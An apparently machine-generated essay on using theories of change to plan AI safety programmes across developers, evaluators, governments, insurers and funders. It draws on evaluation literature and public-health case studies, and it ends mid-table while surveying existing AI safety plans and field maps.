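# Using theories of change to plan AI safety programmes across several sectors

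## What a theory of change is and what organisations gain by sharing one

A theory of change is an explicit account of how and why planned actions should lead to a result, including the assumptions at each step. Charities, foundations and governments use one to plan a programme, decide whether to fund it and, later, find out where it went wrong. An organisation usually writes one for its own work, but several can write one together for a problem that none of them can solve alone. AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, is such a problem because the firms that build the systems, the specialists who test them and the governments that regulate them can each do only part of what is needed.

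What a theory of change includes depends on who asks for it. The *Magenta Book* (2026), the UK central government's guide to evaluation, has a demanding list: the problem, the change sought, the chain of events that should bring it about, the main actors, the people affected, the conditions for success, the assumptions, and the strength of the evidence behind those assumptions.

### A small example

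An activity is what an organisation does, and an output is the activity's immediate product. An outcome is a change in behaviour, capacity, rules or conditions that follows from the output. The impact is the intended long-term result. An assumption is something that must be true for one step to lead to the next.

A job-training course for disadvantaged young people has all of these. Carol Weiss, in *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory* (1995), took such a course apart and listed fifteen things that have to go right. Sorted by the arrow they belong to, they look like this:

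| Arrow | Assumptions |
|---|---|
| From activity (an agency teaches work habits and a trade) to output (young people finish the course) | The classes are within reach. Young people hear about them, sign up and keep attending. Someone pays for stipends or child care where necessary. The trainers are good, and they turn up too. |
| From output to outcome (graduates get jobs) | Graduates have absorbed the lessons and go looking for work. Jobs with adequate pay exist in the trades taught. Employers hire the graduates. |
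| From outcome to impact (graduates become regular workers with good earnings, and fewer turn to crime or depend on welfare) | Graduates perform well. Employers support them. They stay. |

A programme that depends on so many assumptions loses trainees along the way. As an illustration, if each of the fifteen assumptions held for nine trainees in ten, independently of the others, only about 21 per cent (0.9 to the fifteenth power) would get all the way through, and some of those would have found work anyway. Weiss reports that real programmes also have small effects, with employment perhaps 5 to 10 per cent higher among participants than among other people in the best cases. A welfare-to-work programme in San Diego was considered a great success when about 6 per cent more of its participants than of the control group had jobs after two years, and part of that difference had faded by the fifth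 year.

The whole chain also assumes that these young people are out of work because they lack skills and good habits. If the district has few entry-level jobs, or no bus goes near those jobs, the agency can teach the course perfectly and still change very little.

### Logic models and project plans

A logic model is a table or chain of a programme's inputs, activities, outputs and outcomes. For the training course, the inputs might be two trainers and a workshop, the activity a twelve-week course, the output 100 graduates, and the outcome 60 of them in work a year later. A theory of change includes all of this and adds the reasons for expecting each step to lead to the next.

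Another of Weiss's examples shows why the reasons matter. A counselling programme may help a young woman because the counsellor gives her support and insight, serves as a role model, passes on practical information about jobs and money, or refers her to other services. The logic model is the same in all four cases, but the programme the agency should run depends on which explanation is right. If the referrals help most, the agency should hire people who know the local services, and it could perhaps shorten the conversations.

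The UK Government treats logic models and diagrams as representations of a theory of change. Learning for Sustainability's *Theory of Change as a shared learning practice* (2026), a practitioner's account, likewise calls the diagram a summary of a larger conversation. BetterEvaluation, a website on evaluation methods, lists what the longer account should add: how other projects help or hinder, how the local context affects results, what unintended results might follow, how participants come to take part, and what will sustain the results after the project ends. Many documents labelled "theory of change" include none of this. ODI, a British think tank on development, reports in *Theories of Change* (2015) that people understand the approach in "growing and diverse ways", so a funder has to look for the assumptions in a document rather than rely on its title.

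Unlike a theory of change, a project plan records who will do what, by when and with what money. A manager can complete the whole plan without changing anything outside the organisation. Project managers in the British government also practise "benefits management", which means tracking whether the intended benefits appear and acting to secure them. The UK Government notes that this does not cover why and how a change came about. Evaluators study those questions, and they need a theory of change to know where to look.

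### Starting from the end

In backward mapping, planners start with the long-term result, ask what must be true just before it, and repeat the question for each answer until they reach something that somebody can start doing now. In their late-1990s paper *Applying a Theory of Change Approach to the Evaluation of Comprehensive Community Initiatives*, Connell and Kubisch begin with long-term outcomes, then work back through the outcomes just before them, intermediate and early outcomes, activities, and finally resources. If the resources fall short and nobody can raise more, planners revise the outcomes first and then the activities.

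Working backwards from the goal changes the plan in the training example. For a graduate to have steady earnings in three years, an employer must want to keep her. Before that, an employer must hire her, which requires a vacancy in a trade she knows, in a place she can get to. So the first task, before anyone designs a syllabus, is to find out which local employers are short of staff. An agency may never do this if it starts from the course it already teaches.

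Connell and Kubisch found that people readily agree on distant goals, which are too broad to offend anyone, and can usually name their first activities, but struggle with the steps in between. When asked what they expected to be doing in year five, people commonly answered, "Ask us in the fourth year, and we'll tell you." These steps are hard to specify because there is little research on how they connect, and because an intermediate outcome can mean that somebody loses a budget or a job. For example, not everyone who wants pupils to do better also wants the new job descriptions and layoffs that school reform may require.

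The answer also depends on who takes part in the planning. Suppose the goal is less crime in a neighbourhood. Police officers will propose more patrols, urban planners will want to tear down abandoned houses, family therapists will want to help adolescents in violent homes, and residents may know who the drug dealers are. Connell and Kubisch recommend drawing on all of them and then checking that the resulting theory is plausible (evidence and common sense suggest that the activities will produce the outcomes), doable (the money, people and political support will be available) and testable (an evaluator could track it).

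### Where the method came from

Evaluators have used theories of change for over 50 years, according to *Theories of Change in Reality* (Koleros, Adrien and Tyrrell, 2024). By 1972, Weiss was arguing that an evaluation should be based on the theory behind the programme. The term caught on in the 1990s through the Aspen Institute, an American policy organisation, where Weiss and others were trying to evaluate comprehensive community initiatives. These initiatives set out to improve services, schools, housing and jobs in a poor neighbourhood at the same time. Evaluators could not randomly assign whole neighbourhoods to treatment and control groups, and the final results were years away. Weiss proposed that they write down the assumptions behind an initiative and track each one to see which fail, and where.

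The method then spread to other fields. Rogers (2007) recalls in *Theory-Based Evaluation* that its users in 1997 were mostly in health promotion and risk prevention, and that ten years later they included evaluators of energy conservation and supported housing. Aid agencies and charities also adopted it. DFID's *Review of the use of 'Theory of Change' in international development* records that DFID, then Britain's aid ministry, formally used it in its programmes from 2010. Cathy James reviewed the experience of the charity Comic Relief and its partners at about the same time. *State of the Art on Use of Theory of Change* (Goodier, Apgar and Clark, 2018), a guide written for the Swiss government's development agency, treats a theory of change as both a process and a product.

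The wide use of theories of change is weak evidence that they work. *Theory-Based Evaluation in Practice* (Birckmayer and Weiss, 2000) reviewed six published theory-based evaluations and found that the evaluators had not always connected their data to the theory, although the method exposed unnecessary parts of a programme in at least one case. Rogers thought many uses were simplistic. ODI adds that no new tool can by itself remove the institutional incentives that keep organisations from learning.

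### One shared theory and many nested ones

When several organisations work on one problem, they need theories of change at two levels. A system-level theory of change covers the whole problem and shows the outcomes that the organisations must produce together. No single organisation owns it. A nested theory of change covers one organisation's work in more detail, and the results of that work contribute to outcomes named in the system-level theory.

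The goal of a system-level theory for the training example might be that young people across a city hold steady work. Reaching it would need outcomes from the training agency, the employers, the bus company and whoever provides child care. The agency's nested theory would cover recruitment and teaching in detail and end at an outcome that also appears in the shared theory, such as "employers have qualified applicants". Weiss thought it almost impossible to write a detailed theory for an effort as broad as the community initiatives. That is a good reason to keep the shared theory general and leave the detail to the organisations that know it.

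The most obvious benefit of sharing a theory of change is that partners stop undoing each other's work. Weiss imagines a preschool teacher who believes in giving children unconditional affection, but whose supervisor wants them to earn approval by learning their numbers and colours. In the worst case, the two cancel out each other's efforts.

In a hypothetical case from Connell and Kubisch, a foundation gives a neighbourhood initiative $250,000 to $500,000 a year, believing that this is enough to change the neighbourhood and that the local agencies must collaborate. The director of the lead agency thinks the sum is far too small and sees it mainly as a way to attract other funders. She considers collaboration nice but slow. The funder takes "collaboration" to mean joint staff and pooled budgets, while the director takes it to mean more referrals. Both can sign the same proposal and discover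 that they disagree only when they have to divide the money or choose what to measure. It is better to find out earlier. Partnerships also tend to blur responsibility, and a shared theory that names who is responsible for each outcome makes it harder for one partner to use another as cover.

Reaching agreement takes time and political capital from every partner, and a coordinator who demands a strict written theory too early can drive people away. Partners also don't need to agree about everything. Weiss advises evaluators to follow several theories side by side and to drop one only when the evidence has turned against it. Connell and Kubisch accept differing theories as long as they don't contradict each other. This seems right, because partners can carry out a plan with several strands unless those strands require opposite actions.

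### Who has to act in AI safety

An AI safety programme may involve seven sectors, each with some power over the result and a dependence on the others.

- Developers train AI systems, decide when to release them, and can change or withdraw them. They cannot bind their competitors, and caution may cost them customers if the competitors carry on.
- Outside evaluators test systems for dangerous abilities and behaviour. They depend on developers for access and normally have no power to stop a release.
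- Governments can compel disclosure and punish violations. Their reach is limited abroad, and officials often rely on other people for technical knowledge.
- Standards bodies turn good practice into written requirements, which are generally voluntary until a law, a contract or an insurer makes them otherwise.
- Insurers can charge careless firms more, or refuse to cover them. To do this well they need data on losses, and clients who want the cover.
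- Civil society, meaning advocacy groups, unions, professional associations and the like, can expose failures, go to court and speak for the people affected. It cannot alter a system itself.
- Funders decide which of this work gets money, and have to leave the doing of it to others.

Even a modest goal, such as getting a developer to repair a dangerous fault in a system before release, depends on several organisations. An evaluator has to find the fault, which requires access that the developer must grant or a government must compel. Somebody must already have written down what counts as dangerous. Once the developer learns of the fault, it has to accept a delay, and it will do so more easily if its rivals face the same rule. A funder could therefore pay for all the testing without any fault being repaired.

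### Contribution

"Did we cause it?" is a bad question to ask about a result like this, because the answer can give an organisation too much credit or too little. Suppose the developer repairs the fault, and that the evaluator's report, the government's access rule and the developer's own decision were each necessary. Each of the three can truthfully claim that the repair would not have happened without it. If each then takes full credit, one repair is counted three times. Contributions are undercounted when either of two evaluators would have found the fault without the other. Removing one of them changes nothing, so by the same test neither contributed to the repair.

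Contribution is the more useful idea. To claim it is to argue, with justification, that an intervention was one cause of a result, though not necessarily the only one. Learning for Sustainability suggests that planners separate what they control, what they may influence and what they hope to contribute to. For example, an organisation that evaluates AI systems controls the quality of its tests, may influence how the developer responds to the results, and hopes to contribute to reducing the number of dangerous systems in use.

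The claim still needs to be justified, and the UK Government's *Magenta Book Annex A* (2026) gives four conditions for doing so. The theory of change must be plausible, and at least some of the key players must agree with it. The organisation must have carried out its activities as the theory set out. Evidence must show that the expected results followed for each link in the theory. Somebody must also have examined the other influences, and either shown that they made no significant difference or acknowledged their share. An organisation that meets all four conditions has a reasoned case that deserves some confidence, but it does not have proof or a precise figure for the size of its effect.

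Connell and Kubisch proposed a similar test and conceded that the most skeptical researchers would probably reject it. They defended it by arguing that whole communities cannot be randomised, and that a large change needs a less rigorous comparison than a small one. The second argument is hard to apply to AI safety, where success may mean that an accident never happens, which leaves no large change to observe. Partners then have to base their claims on earlier steps in the theory of change, such as whether evaluators found faults and developers fixed them.

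## When a single intervention is not enough

A single-lever intervention acts on one factor that helps to cause or sustain a problem and leaves the other factors as they are. Most organisations work this way because they have the skills and authority to change only one thing. When one lever is not enough, planners need to know why, because the remedies differ. If a necessary condition is missing, they may need another partner, but if they have done too little of the right thing, they may do better to spend more on the same lever.

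### Other conditions are missing

In the late 2000s the Peruvian government gave laptops to children in poor rural schools through the One Laptop per Child scheme. The Inter-American Development Bank ran a randomised evaluation in 319 primary schools. After fifteen months, the scheme had raised the number of computers per pupil from 0.12 to 1.18, and children used them much more, both in class and at home. Their maths and language scores were no better than in the comparison schools, although they did somewhat better on tests of general reasoning.

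The evaluators pointed out that the laptops had little software tied to the maths and language curriculum, and that teachers had little guidance on how to use them in lessons. The government had supplied the laptops, which were the easiest part to buy, but a child learning arithmetic from a computer also needs a suitable program and a teacher who knows how to use it.

Smith, Singleton and colleagues make a similar claim about AI on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to do good cost-effectively. They argue that technical solutions will not prevent misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims their makers did not intend) if economic and geopolitical pressures reward developers for speed. They offer no data for this, but it is plausible, because a developer that knows how to make a system safer must also be willing to spend the time.

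### One link in a long chain breaks

A programme's success often depends on a sequence of steps, and it can do well at the early ones and still fail. *Outcomes of implementing a coaching-based WHO Safe Childbirth Checklist program in India* (Semrau, Hirschhorn and colleagues, 2017) reports a large trial of one such programme in Uttar Pradesh. Nurses and doctors coached birth attendants to use a checklist of practices such as washing their hands, taking the mother's blood pressure and giving a drug to prevent bleeding. The coaching was supposed to increase use of the checklist, which was supposed to improve care and thereby save lives.

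Sixty health facilities received the coaching for eight months and sixty similar ones did not. The coaches made an average of 42 of the 43 planned visits. After two months, attendants in the coached facilities performed 73 per cent of the practices that observers measured, compared with 42 per cent in the others. The trial followed 157,689 women. The share of births that ended in a death or a serious complication for the mother within a week was about the same in both groups, at 15.1 per cent with coaching and 15.3 per cent without.

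Nobody knows which step failed. Even with coaching, attendants washed their hands properly in only 35 per cent of births. They took blood pressure more often but did not use magnesium sulphate more often, although it prevents seizures in women with dangerously high blood pressure. The programme supplied no drugs or clinical training, and it could not improve the mothers' nutrition or the hospitals that took the difficult cases. Semrau and colleagues did not measure most of these factors, so they can only list them as possible explanations.

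More coaching would probably not have solved the problem. *Coaching Intensity, Adherence to Essential Birth Practices, and Health Outcomes* (Barnhart, Spiegelman and colleagues, 2020) found that attendants who received more frequent coaching followed the practices more closely, but that mothers and babies were no healthier. The practices may still help. *Does adherence to evidence-based practices during childbirth prevent perinatal mortality?*, an analysis of 3,274 births from the same trial, found that each additional practice was associated with 18 per cent lower odds that the baby was stillborn or died in its first week. This evidence is weaker than the trial's, because attendants may complete more of the practices when a birth is going well.

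A funder who had measured only the attendants' behaviour would have called the programme a success.

### The system compensates

Some interventions fail because people respond in ways that cancel the effect, which is known as policy resistance. They may simply go back to old habits. *From complex social interventions to interventions in complex social systems* (Moore, Evans and colleagues, 2018) describes how hospital staff with settled routines can "wash the change out of the system". Something like this happened in Uttar Pradesh, where attendants used the checklist at 57 per cent of admissions during the coaching but at only 17 per cent four months after it ended.

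People can also obey a rule and defeat its purpose. Since 1989, Mexico City has banned most drivers from using their cars on one weekday a week, according to the last digit of the licence plate, but a household with two cars can still drive every day. Davis (2008), in *The Effect of Driving Restrictions on Air Quality in Mexico City*, found no evidence that the air became cleaner. Instead, the number of vehicles in circulation rose, and the mix shifted towards those that pollute more.

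The city extended the ban to Saturdays in July 2008, so that each car would be off the road one Saturday a month. An official forecast predicted that vehicles would emit 16 or 17 per cent less of three pollutants on Saturdays. *Saturday Driving Restrictions Fail to Improve Air Quality in Mexico City* (Davis, 2017) checked this against hourly readings from the city's monitoring stations. The average effect across eight pollutants was very close to zero. Carbon monoxide fell by 2.8 per cent, and no other pollutant showed a clear fall.

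Nearly all drivers obeyed the ban, so poor enforcement does not explain the result. Drivers did not switch to public transport either, because the number of passengers on buses and trains did not rise. The ban had removed one way of making a journey, but people still wanted to make it, and Davis concludes that drivers probably got lifts from other people or took taxis. He had no direct count of either and inferred this from what the other records rule out. He also estimates that the Saturday ban cost drivers between $72 million and $270 million a year in money and inconvenience.

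### The harm moves elsewhere

An intervention can reduce the harm it targets while another harm grows to replace it. OxyContin is a prescription painkiller that releases the opioid oxycodone over twelve hours. People misused it by crushing the pills to get the whole dose at once. In August 2010 its manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, replaced the old pills with ones that turn gummy when crushed.

Evans, Lieber and Power (2018), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, argue that many users switched to heroin after the drug was reformulated. Heroin deaths began to climb the following month, and the death rate rose fourfold in four years. The increase was greatest in the states where heroin had been easiest to find and oxycodone use had been highest. Deaths from other opioids stopped rising, but combined deaths from heroin and other opioids did not fall. Evans and colleagues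 estimate that one heroin death replaced each opioid death that the new pills prevented.

Other researchers dispute part of this account. *The OxyContin Reformulation Revisited* (2021) found that users moved largely to generic oxycodone, and that the new pills had no statistically significant effect on opioid deaths. It accepts that some people may have switched to heroin but rejects the claim that the reformulation was the only cause of the heroin epidemic. The two accounts lead to different remedies. If most users went to generic oxycodone, making those pills harder to crush as well might have helped, but no rule about pills would have helped those who went to heroin. In both accounts, users found a substitute and deaths did not fall. The reformulation might still lead fewer people to start misusing OxyContin, but that benefit would take more years to appear.

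Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, expects the same of AI laws that impose stricter duties on higher-risk systems. A firm might split a high-risk system into parts that each escape the rules, or pass the risk on to its customers. Paz presents no data, and his claim that better risk assessment cannot solve the problem goes further than his argument supports. Whether harm moves depends on the available substitutes. A rule that covers only the largest developers will displace little harm if nobody else can build comparable systems, but much more once smaller firms can.

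### The effect needs a threshold

The right intervention may do little until it is applied on a large enough scale. Measles vaccination is an example. In a population without immunity, one infected person infects roughly 12 to 18 others. If we take 15 as the figure and assume a perfect vaccine, each case infects 15 × (1 − *p*) others, where *p* is the share of people vaccinated. Raising coverage from 80 to 90 per cent lowers this number from 3 to 1.5, so outbreaks still grow. At 95 per cent it falls to 0.75, and outbreaks die out.

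In England, coverage of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine among two-year-olds fell to about 80 per cent in 2003–04, after an unfounded scare linking the vaccine to autism. Confirmed measles cases in England and Wales rose from 56 in 1998 to more than 1,300 in 2008, when health officials declared that the disease was again spreading continuously within the country.

Vaccination protects most of the people who receive it even when coverage is low, but other interventions may achieve almost nothing until coverage reaches a threshold. An agreement among AI developers to delay risky releases could be one example, because the firms that sign may abandon it if a large competitor stays out.

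Thresholds are not always a reason for a broad programme. If a funder has enough money to get one intervention past its threshold, spreading the money over four may leave all four below theirs.

### Multiplying the conditions

Simple arithmetic shows when it helps to work on several conditions. In the earlier example, a developer has to repair a dangerous fault before it releases an AI system. Suppose this requires four conditions: an evaluator has access to the system, the evaluator finds the fault, a written standard classes the fault as dangerous, and the developer accepts the delay. The numbers below are illustrative. Assuming the conditions are independent, the chance of success is their four probabilities multiplied together.

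| Situation | Chance of each condition | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Four middling conditions | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.13 |
| One of them made certain | 1.0, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.22 |
| All four improved | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.41 |
| One weak condition, three strong | 0.2, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.15 |
| The weak one improved | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.66 |

When four conditions each have a probability of 0.6, even a perfect intervention on one of them leaves the repair unlikely, with a 0.22 chance of success. A programme that raises all four probabilities to 0.8 almost doubles that chance, to 0.41. But this comparison favours the programme a little, because it adds 0.8 in total across the four probabilities, while the single intervention adds only 0.4. If the programme spread 0.4 evenly, each probability would rise to 0.7 and the chance of success would be 0.24, barely better than 0.22.

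The main reason to run a programme is that a single intervention can raise the chance of success only so far. Once the evaluator is certain to have access, more spending on access cannot raise that chance above 0.22, so any further improvement has to come from working on something else.

When only one condition is weak, however, a single intervention is the right choice. Raising that condition from 0.2 to 0.9 raises the chance of success from 0.15 to 0.66. The weak condition is the binding constraint, the one whose improvement would currently do most for the result. Adding 0.1 to it raises the chance of success by about 0.07, while adding 0.1 to a strong condition raises it by less than 0.02. If both improvements cost the same, the weak condition is the better place to start, but if it costs five times as much to improve, a strong one is better.

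The condition that most limits success changes as the work proceeds. Once the weak condition reaches 0.9, it is no weaker than the others, and a funder who keeps paying to improve it gets much less for the money.

These calculations are only as accurate as the guesses behind them. If a planner puts the three other conditions at 0.9 each when they are really at 0.6, raising the weak condition to 0.9 gives a 0.19 chance of success, not the 0.66 the planner expects. Organisations are probably prone to this mistake because they know the obstacles in their own field well and tend to assume that other people's part of the work is going fine.

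Treating the conditions as independent is also a strong assumption. A government that requires developers to admit evaluators may well require them to fix the problems the evaluators find. If the four middling conditions, each with a 0.6 chance of holding, always held or failed together, the chance of success would be 0.6 rather than 0.13. For the same reason, one well-drafted law that improves several conditions at once can achieve as much as a programme of several interventions.

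### When any one safeguard will do

When each of several measures could prevent the harm by itself, adding measures instead raises the chance of success. Suppose, again for illustration, that a developer has four safeguards against a dangerous use of its system: a filter that refuses dangerous requests, a check on who may open an account, a monitor that cuts off suspicious users, and a second filter on the system's answers. If each works with probability 0.6, independently of the others, all four fail with probability 0.4⁴, or about 0.03, so the probability that at least one works is about 0.97.

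None of these safeguards has to be perfect, and losing one partner does little damage. The danger is that the safeguards fail together. Suppose a shared fault disables all four with probability 0.2, perhaps because they all rely on the same AI model to recognise danger, and each works with probability 0.75 when the fault is absent. Each safeguard still works 60 per cent of the time overall, so testing each one separately would not reveal the problem. But the chance that at least one works is now only 0.80, so the harm gets through about eight times as often as it would if the safeguards failed independently.

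Adding a fifth safeguard with the same weakness leaves the figure at 0.80. The money would be better spent on removing the shared fault or on a safeguard without it. Planners should therefore establish early whether the measures in their theory of change are all necessary or whether any one would do, because a diagram with four arrows pointing at one box looks the same in both cases.

### Single measures that worked

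Some major successes in public health came from single measures. In the United States, national health surveys found that the average blood lead level fell 78 per cent, from about 12.8 micrograms per decilitre in the late 1970s to 2.8 around 1990. Most of the fall came from taking lead out of petrol, although manufacturers also stopped using lead solder in food cans during those years. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

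Adding folic acid to flour is another example. This B vitamin prevents many neural tube defects, which are severe malformations of the brain and spine, if a woman has enough of it around the time she conceives. In 1991 a randomised trial by Britain's Medical Research Council found that it cut the risk by 72 per cent among women who had already had an affected pregnancy. After Canada made fortification compulsory in 1998, the rate of these defects in seven provinces fell by 46 per cent, from 1.58 to 0.86 per 1,000 births. Before-and-after comparisons are usually weak evidence, but the trial had already established that folic acid prevents the defects.

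Both measures avoided the problems described above. A few refineries and mills could make the change for everyone. Drivers had no reason to look for leaded petrol once unleaded worked in their cars, and fortified bread tasted the same. Most importantly, fortification removed steps from the chain. Persuading women to take a supplement instead often fails, because each woman has to hear the advice, buy the pills and start taking them before she knows she is pregnant, and many pregnancies are unplanned. A planner who faces a long list of necessary conditions should ask whether another intervention would make many of them unnecessary.

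Smith and colleagues argue for changing whole systems, but the successes they cite include a simple remedy. They credit oral rehydration therapy, a drink of water, sugar and salts, with saving tens of millions of people from diarrhoeal diseases since the 1970s. They add that supply problems still keep it from many who need it.

A single measure sometimes succeeds because other people have already created the conditions for it. Moore and colleagues give the example of laws against smoking in enclosed public places. Earlier research on second-hand smoke had weakened the objection that such laws violated civil liberties, and the public had come to accept an idea it once thought authoritarian. Moore and colleagues call this a tipping point, when the right conditions for change have come together. According to studies, the laws reduced bar and restaurant workers' exposure to smoke and encouraged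 people to keep their homes smoke-free. Bans on smoking in cars with children followed. The same laws might have failed twenty years earlier, so it would be a mistake to copy them in a country where nobody has yet made the case for them.

### What coordination costs

A programme is also harder to coordinate than a single intervention. Seven organisations form 21 pairs that may need to talk to each other, compared with three pairs among three organisations. Meetings take staff time away from testing systems or drafting rules. The programme may have to wait for its slowest member, and a partner whose consent is necessary can hold out for a change that suits it.

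The effort spent on coordination can easily outweigh a small advantage from spreading the work. In the illustrative example, sharing a total improvement of 0.4 equally among four conditions gave a chance of success of 0.24, compared with 0.22 for putting it all into one. If coordination uses up a quarter of the effort, each condition rises only to 0.675 and the chance of success falls to 0.21, so the partners would do slightly better to give all their money to one of them.

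Breadth does not guarantee results, as some large community programmes against heart disease showed. A programme of weak measures can be as ineffective as a single weak measure, and the reason is harder to find. Coordination is worthwhile when a single intervention could not achieve enough even at its best, and when the partners can change conditions that no organisation could change alone.

### Choosing between one lever and a programme

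A planner can make a first choice in an afternoon, with rough numbers and a few people who know the other sectors.

1. List what must be true for the result to occur. Mark which items are necessary and which are alternatives, and check whether a different intervention would remove some of them.
2. Give each necessary condition a low and a high probability. Someone from outside the organisation should estimate the conditions that the organisation does not control.
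3. Suppose the proposed lever works perfectly, and multiply the remaining probabilities. This gives the ceiling. With four middling conditions it was 0.22, and with one weak condition it was 0.73. A low ceiling does not rule out a cheap lever, since going from 0.13 to 0.22 may be well worth the money when the harm is severe.
4. Ask the people whom the intervention will affect what they would do the day after it starts. If they have an easy substitute, extend the intervention to cover it or choose another lever, and in either case plan to measure the total harm.
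5. Find out whether the effect has a threshold and whether the budget is large enough to reach it.
6. If the single lever still looks good, fund it and keep an eye on the other conditions. If its ceiling is too low, name the partners who could raise the other conditions, subtract a realistic amount for coordination, and start a programme only if it still comes out ahead.

If the answer changes between the low and high estimates, the easiest next step is usually to investigate the condition that causes the change. In the example of the AI fault, a planner who doesn't know whether developers would accept a delay could ask several of them and check what they did the last time an evaluator reported a serious fault shortly before a release.

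## What AI safety organisations have drawn so far

A search up to October 2026 found no published theory of change for AI safety that organisations from several sectors had agreed on. The field has produced plans for single organisations, maps of who does what work, and proposals for coordinating several sectors. A planner can borrow from all of them, although most leave out which organisation must produce each outcome and which one needs it next.

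### Plans for one organisation

PauseAI is a campaign group that wants a worldwide halt to developing the most advanced AI until people know how to do so safely and under democratic control. Its *Theory of Change* starts from that goal and gives three reasons why nobody has paused yet: companies and countries are racing each other, people underestimate how fast AI is improving, and the danger is psychologically hard to take in.

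PauseAI sees two ways to get a pause. A few countries could start negotiating a treaty that others join later. Alternatively, one of the companies that dominate the supply of AI chips could stop work. Nvidia designs nearly all the chips used for training, TSMC makes them, and ASML builds the machines TSMC uses. PauseAI's role is to recruit members, protest, lobby and inform the public.

Having two routes is a strength, because the campaign can continue if one of them closes. The weak step in PauseAI's reasoning is its assumption, when arguing for lobbying, that politicians mainly lack information and emotional insight. PauseAI itself accepts that politicians who understood the risks might still refuse to slow down, because their countries gain from leading the race. A well-informed minister may do nothing until rival countries are ready to act too, so the plan needs a step that gets countries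 to act together. PauseAI mentions that treaties often begin at summits, but gives no dates, partners or measures of progress for getting to one.

The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) is a research centre that opened in September 2023 and provides offices and support to researchers and small organisations. Fox, Brozowski and colleagues presented its theory of change as a causal graph with four outputs: a good place to do research, financial stability for new researchers and organisations, a leading centre in London, and training for newcomers in a range of approaches. They wanted LISA's alumni to be moving into key jobs in industry, universities and government within two years. They also listed ways the plan could fail. One was that some researchers might do badly, so LISA would support many different lines of research and ask its fellows to report every three months.

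The plan depends on employers that LISA doesn't control. Fox and colleagues justify the centre partly by pointing out that strong graduates of training programmes struggle to find AI safety jobs because there are so few. New organisations that start at LISA may create some of the jobs its alumni need, but companies and governments would have to create the rest. In a later overview, LISA describes its work as giving AI safety projects "the resources, community, and support" they need, which is closer to what it can control.

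A commenter on the post by Fox and colleagues raised three concerns. The first was that organisations tend to neglect a theory of change once they have written it, especially when it doesn't say who does what by when. The second was that the last stages of LISA's plan relied on a single channel, with no alternative if it failed. The third was that the plan was long, with many stages at which it could be delayed or fail, while AI was developing very fast. The complaint about dates is only partly fair, given the two-year goals, but these don't tell a partner when each step is due.

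The reader suggested a critical path plan, like the one NASA used for Apollo. Managers estimate how long each task will take and identify which tasks must wait for others. The longest chain of dependent tasks gives the earliest possible finishing date. This would supply the missing dates, but LISA would still have to design a second channel, because every task in the chain would remain necessary.

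### Theories of impact and theories of victory

People who work on AI governance, meaning the laws and institutions that shape AI, have several other names for this kind of reasoning. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, covers five terms for theories of change, along with 69 terms for advanced AI itself. Usage varies, but the main differences are these:

| Term | What it usually covers | What a theory of change adds |
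|---|---|---|
| Theory of impact, or path to impact | Why one project, policy or career would reduce the risk | The assumptions at each step and the other actors it depends on |
| Theory of victory | A lasting state of safety and a broad strategy for reaching it | Steps specific enough to carry out and check |
| Strategic approach | A set of shared views on the problem, what success looks like, useful historical parallels and intermediate goals | The causal links between the intermediate goals and the result |

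Convergence Analysis, in *AI governance needs a theory of victory*, gives the fullest account of the second term. The goal is "existential security", in which the risk that AI permanently ruins humanity's future is negligible, either indefinitely or for long enough to plan what comes next. The strategy must be plausible, must tell people what to do, and must work in a range of possible futures, so it will probably be a set of conditional plans. Convergence Analysis discusses three candidates:

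- an international moratorium on AI beyond a certain level
- an "AI Leviathan", meaning a single well-controlled AI system or agency with the power to enforce safety
- "defensive acceleration", in which defensive uses of AI advance faster than offensive ones.

Convergence Analysis suggests that an acceptable end state should have an expected time to failure of hundreds or thousands of years. This standard is weaker than it sounds, because if the chance of failure is the same every year, an expected time of 1,000 years means a 0.1 per cent chance each year and nearly 10 per cent over a century. Few people would call that negligible, so partners who adopt existential security as their goal should first agree on a numerical standard.

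A theory of victory also leaves much of the planning undone. BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, described the idea in its notes as similar to the strategy it wanted but "maybe less action-oriented". *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) interviewed people who already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, and a handful of them said that people in AI safety spend too much time on theories of impact.

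### Maps of the field

An early map of the field appears in a series of forum posts from late 2022 about movement building, which means recruiting and supporting people who work on AI safety. The series divides the AI safety community into four overlapping groups, which work on strategy, governance, technical research and movement building. It compares the community to a government, with strategy as the executive branch and movement building as the personnel office.

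Readers asked how the groups relate and whether strategists should direct the rest, but the author had no settled answer, so the map has overlapping circles but no arrows. It covers only people who consider themselves part of the AI safety community. Insurers and standards bodies are missing, and government appears mainly as an analogy.

The second post proposes three measures of success: the number of contributors, the quality and amount of their work, and how well they coordinate. For example, a movement builder might count the people in particular roles or ask heads of organisations whether they are satisfied with collaboration. The post warns that progress on these measures is not necessarily progress on safety, since a large, well-coordinated community could be following a bad strategy.

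Later maps are more detailed. By December 2024, the map on AISafety.com showed 247 actors in ten categories. A newcomer with six to twelve months in the field drew a more recent map to try to show how the different kinds of work link together, but left it to others to find the bottlenecks. *Advanced AI governance*, another literature review, covers research on the main actors, their levers over AI and ways to influence how they use those levers. Partnership on AI has mapped the organisations involved in AI assurance, which means checking that AI systems are trustworthy, and has made recommendations.

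These maps help a planner decide whom to invite. To build a theory of change, the planner still has to ask each invitee what they could deliver and what they would need from the others.

### SyDFAIS

SyDFAIS, the Systemic Design Framework for AI Safety Field-Building, is a January 2025 proposal for turning a map of the field into a plan. Field-building means strengthening a whole field, including its people, knowledge and funding, instead of a single organisation. Systemic design combines the study of how a system behaves with methods for designing changes to it. The author spent about 20 hours on research for the proposal, which was a final project for a BlueDot Impact course, and used BlueDot as the case study.

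The framework has seven steps. The author carried out part of the first and only illustrated or proposed the others.

| Step | What the proposal contains | How far it went |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Frame the system | The AISafety.com count of actors and categories | Partly carried out, with an existing map |
| 2. Listen to the people in it | Questions about how organisations work together | Proposed |
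| 3. Understand why it behaves as it does | Two example chains of causes and some possible levers | Illustrated |
| 4. Define the desired future | Example goals for individuals, organisations and society | Illustrated, without consulting the organisations |
| 5. Explore what could be done | Examples such as shared measures of progress and faster funding | Illustrated |
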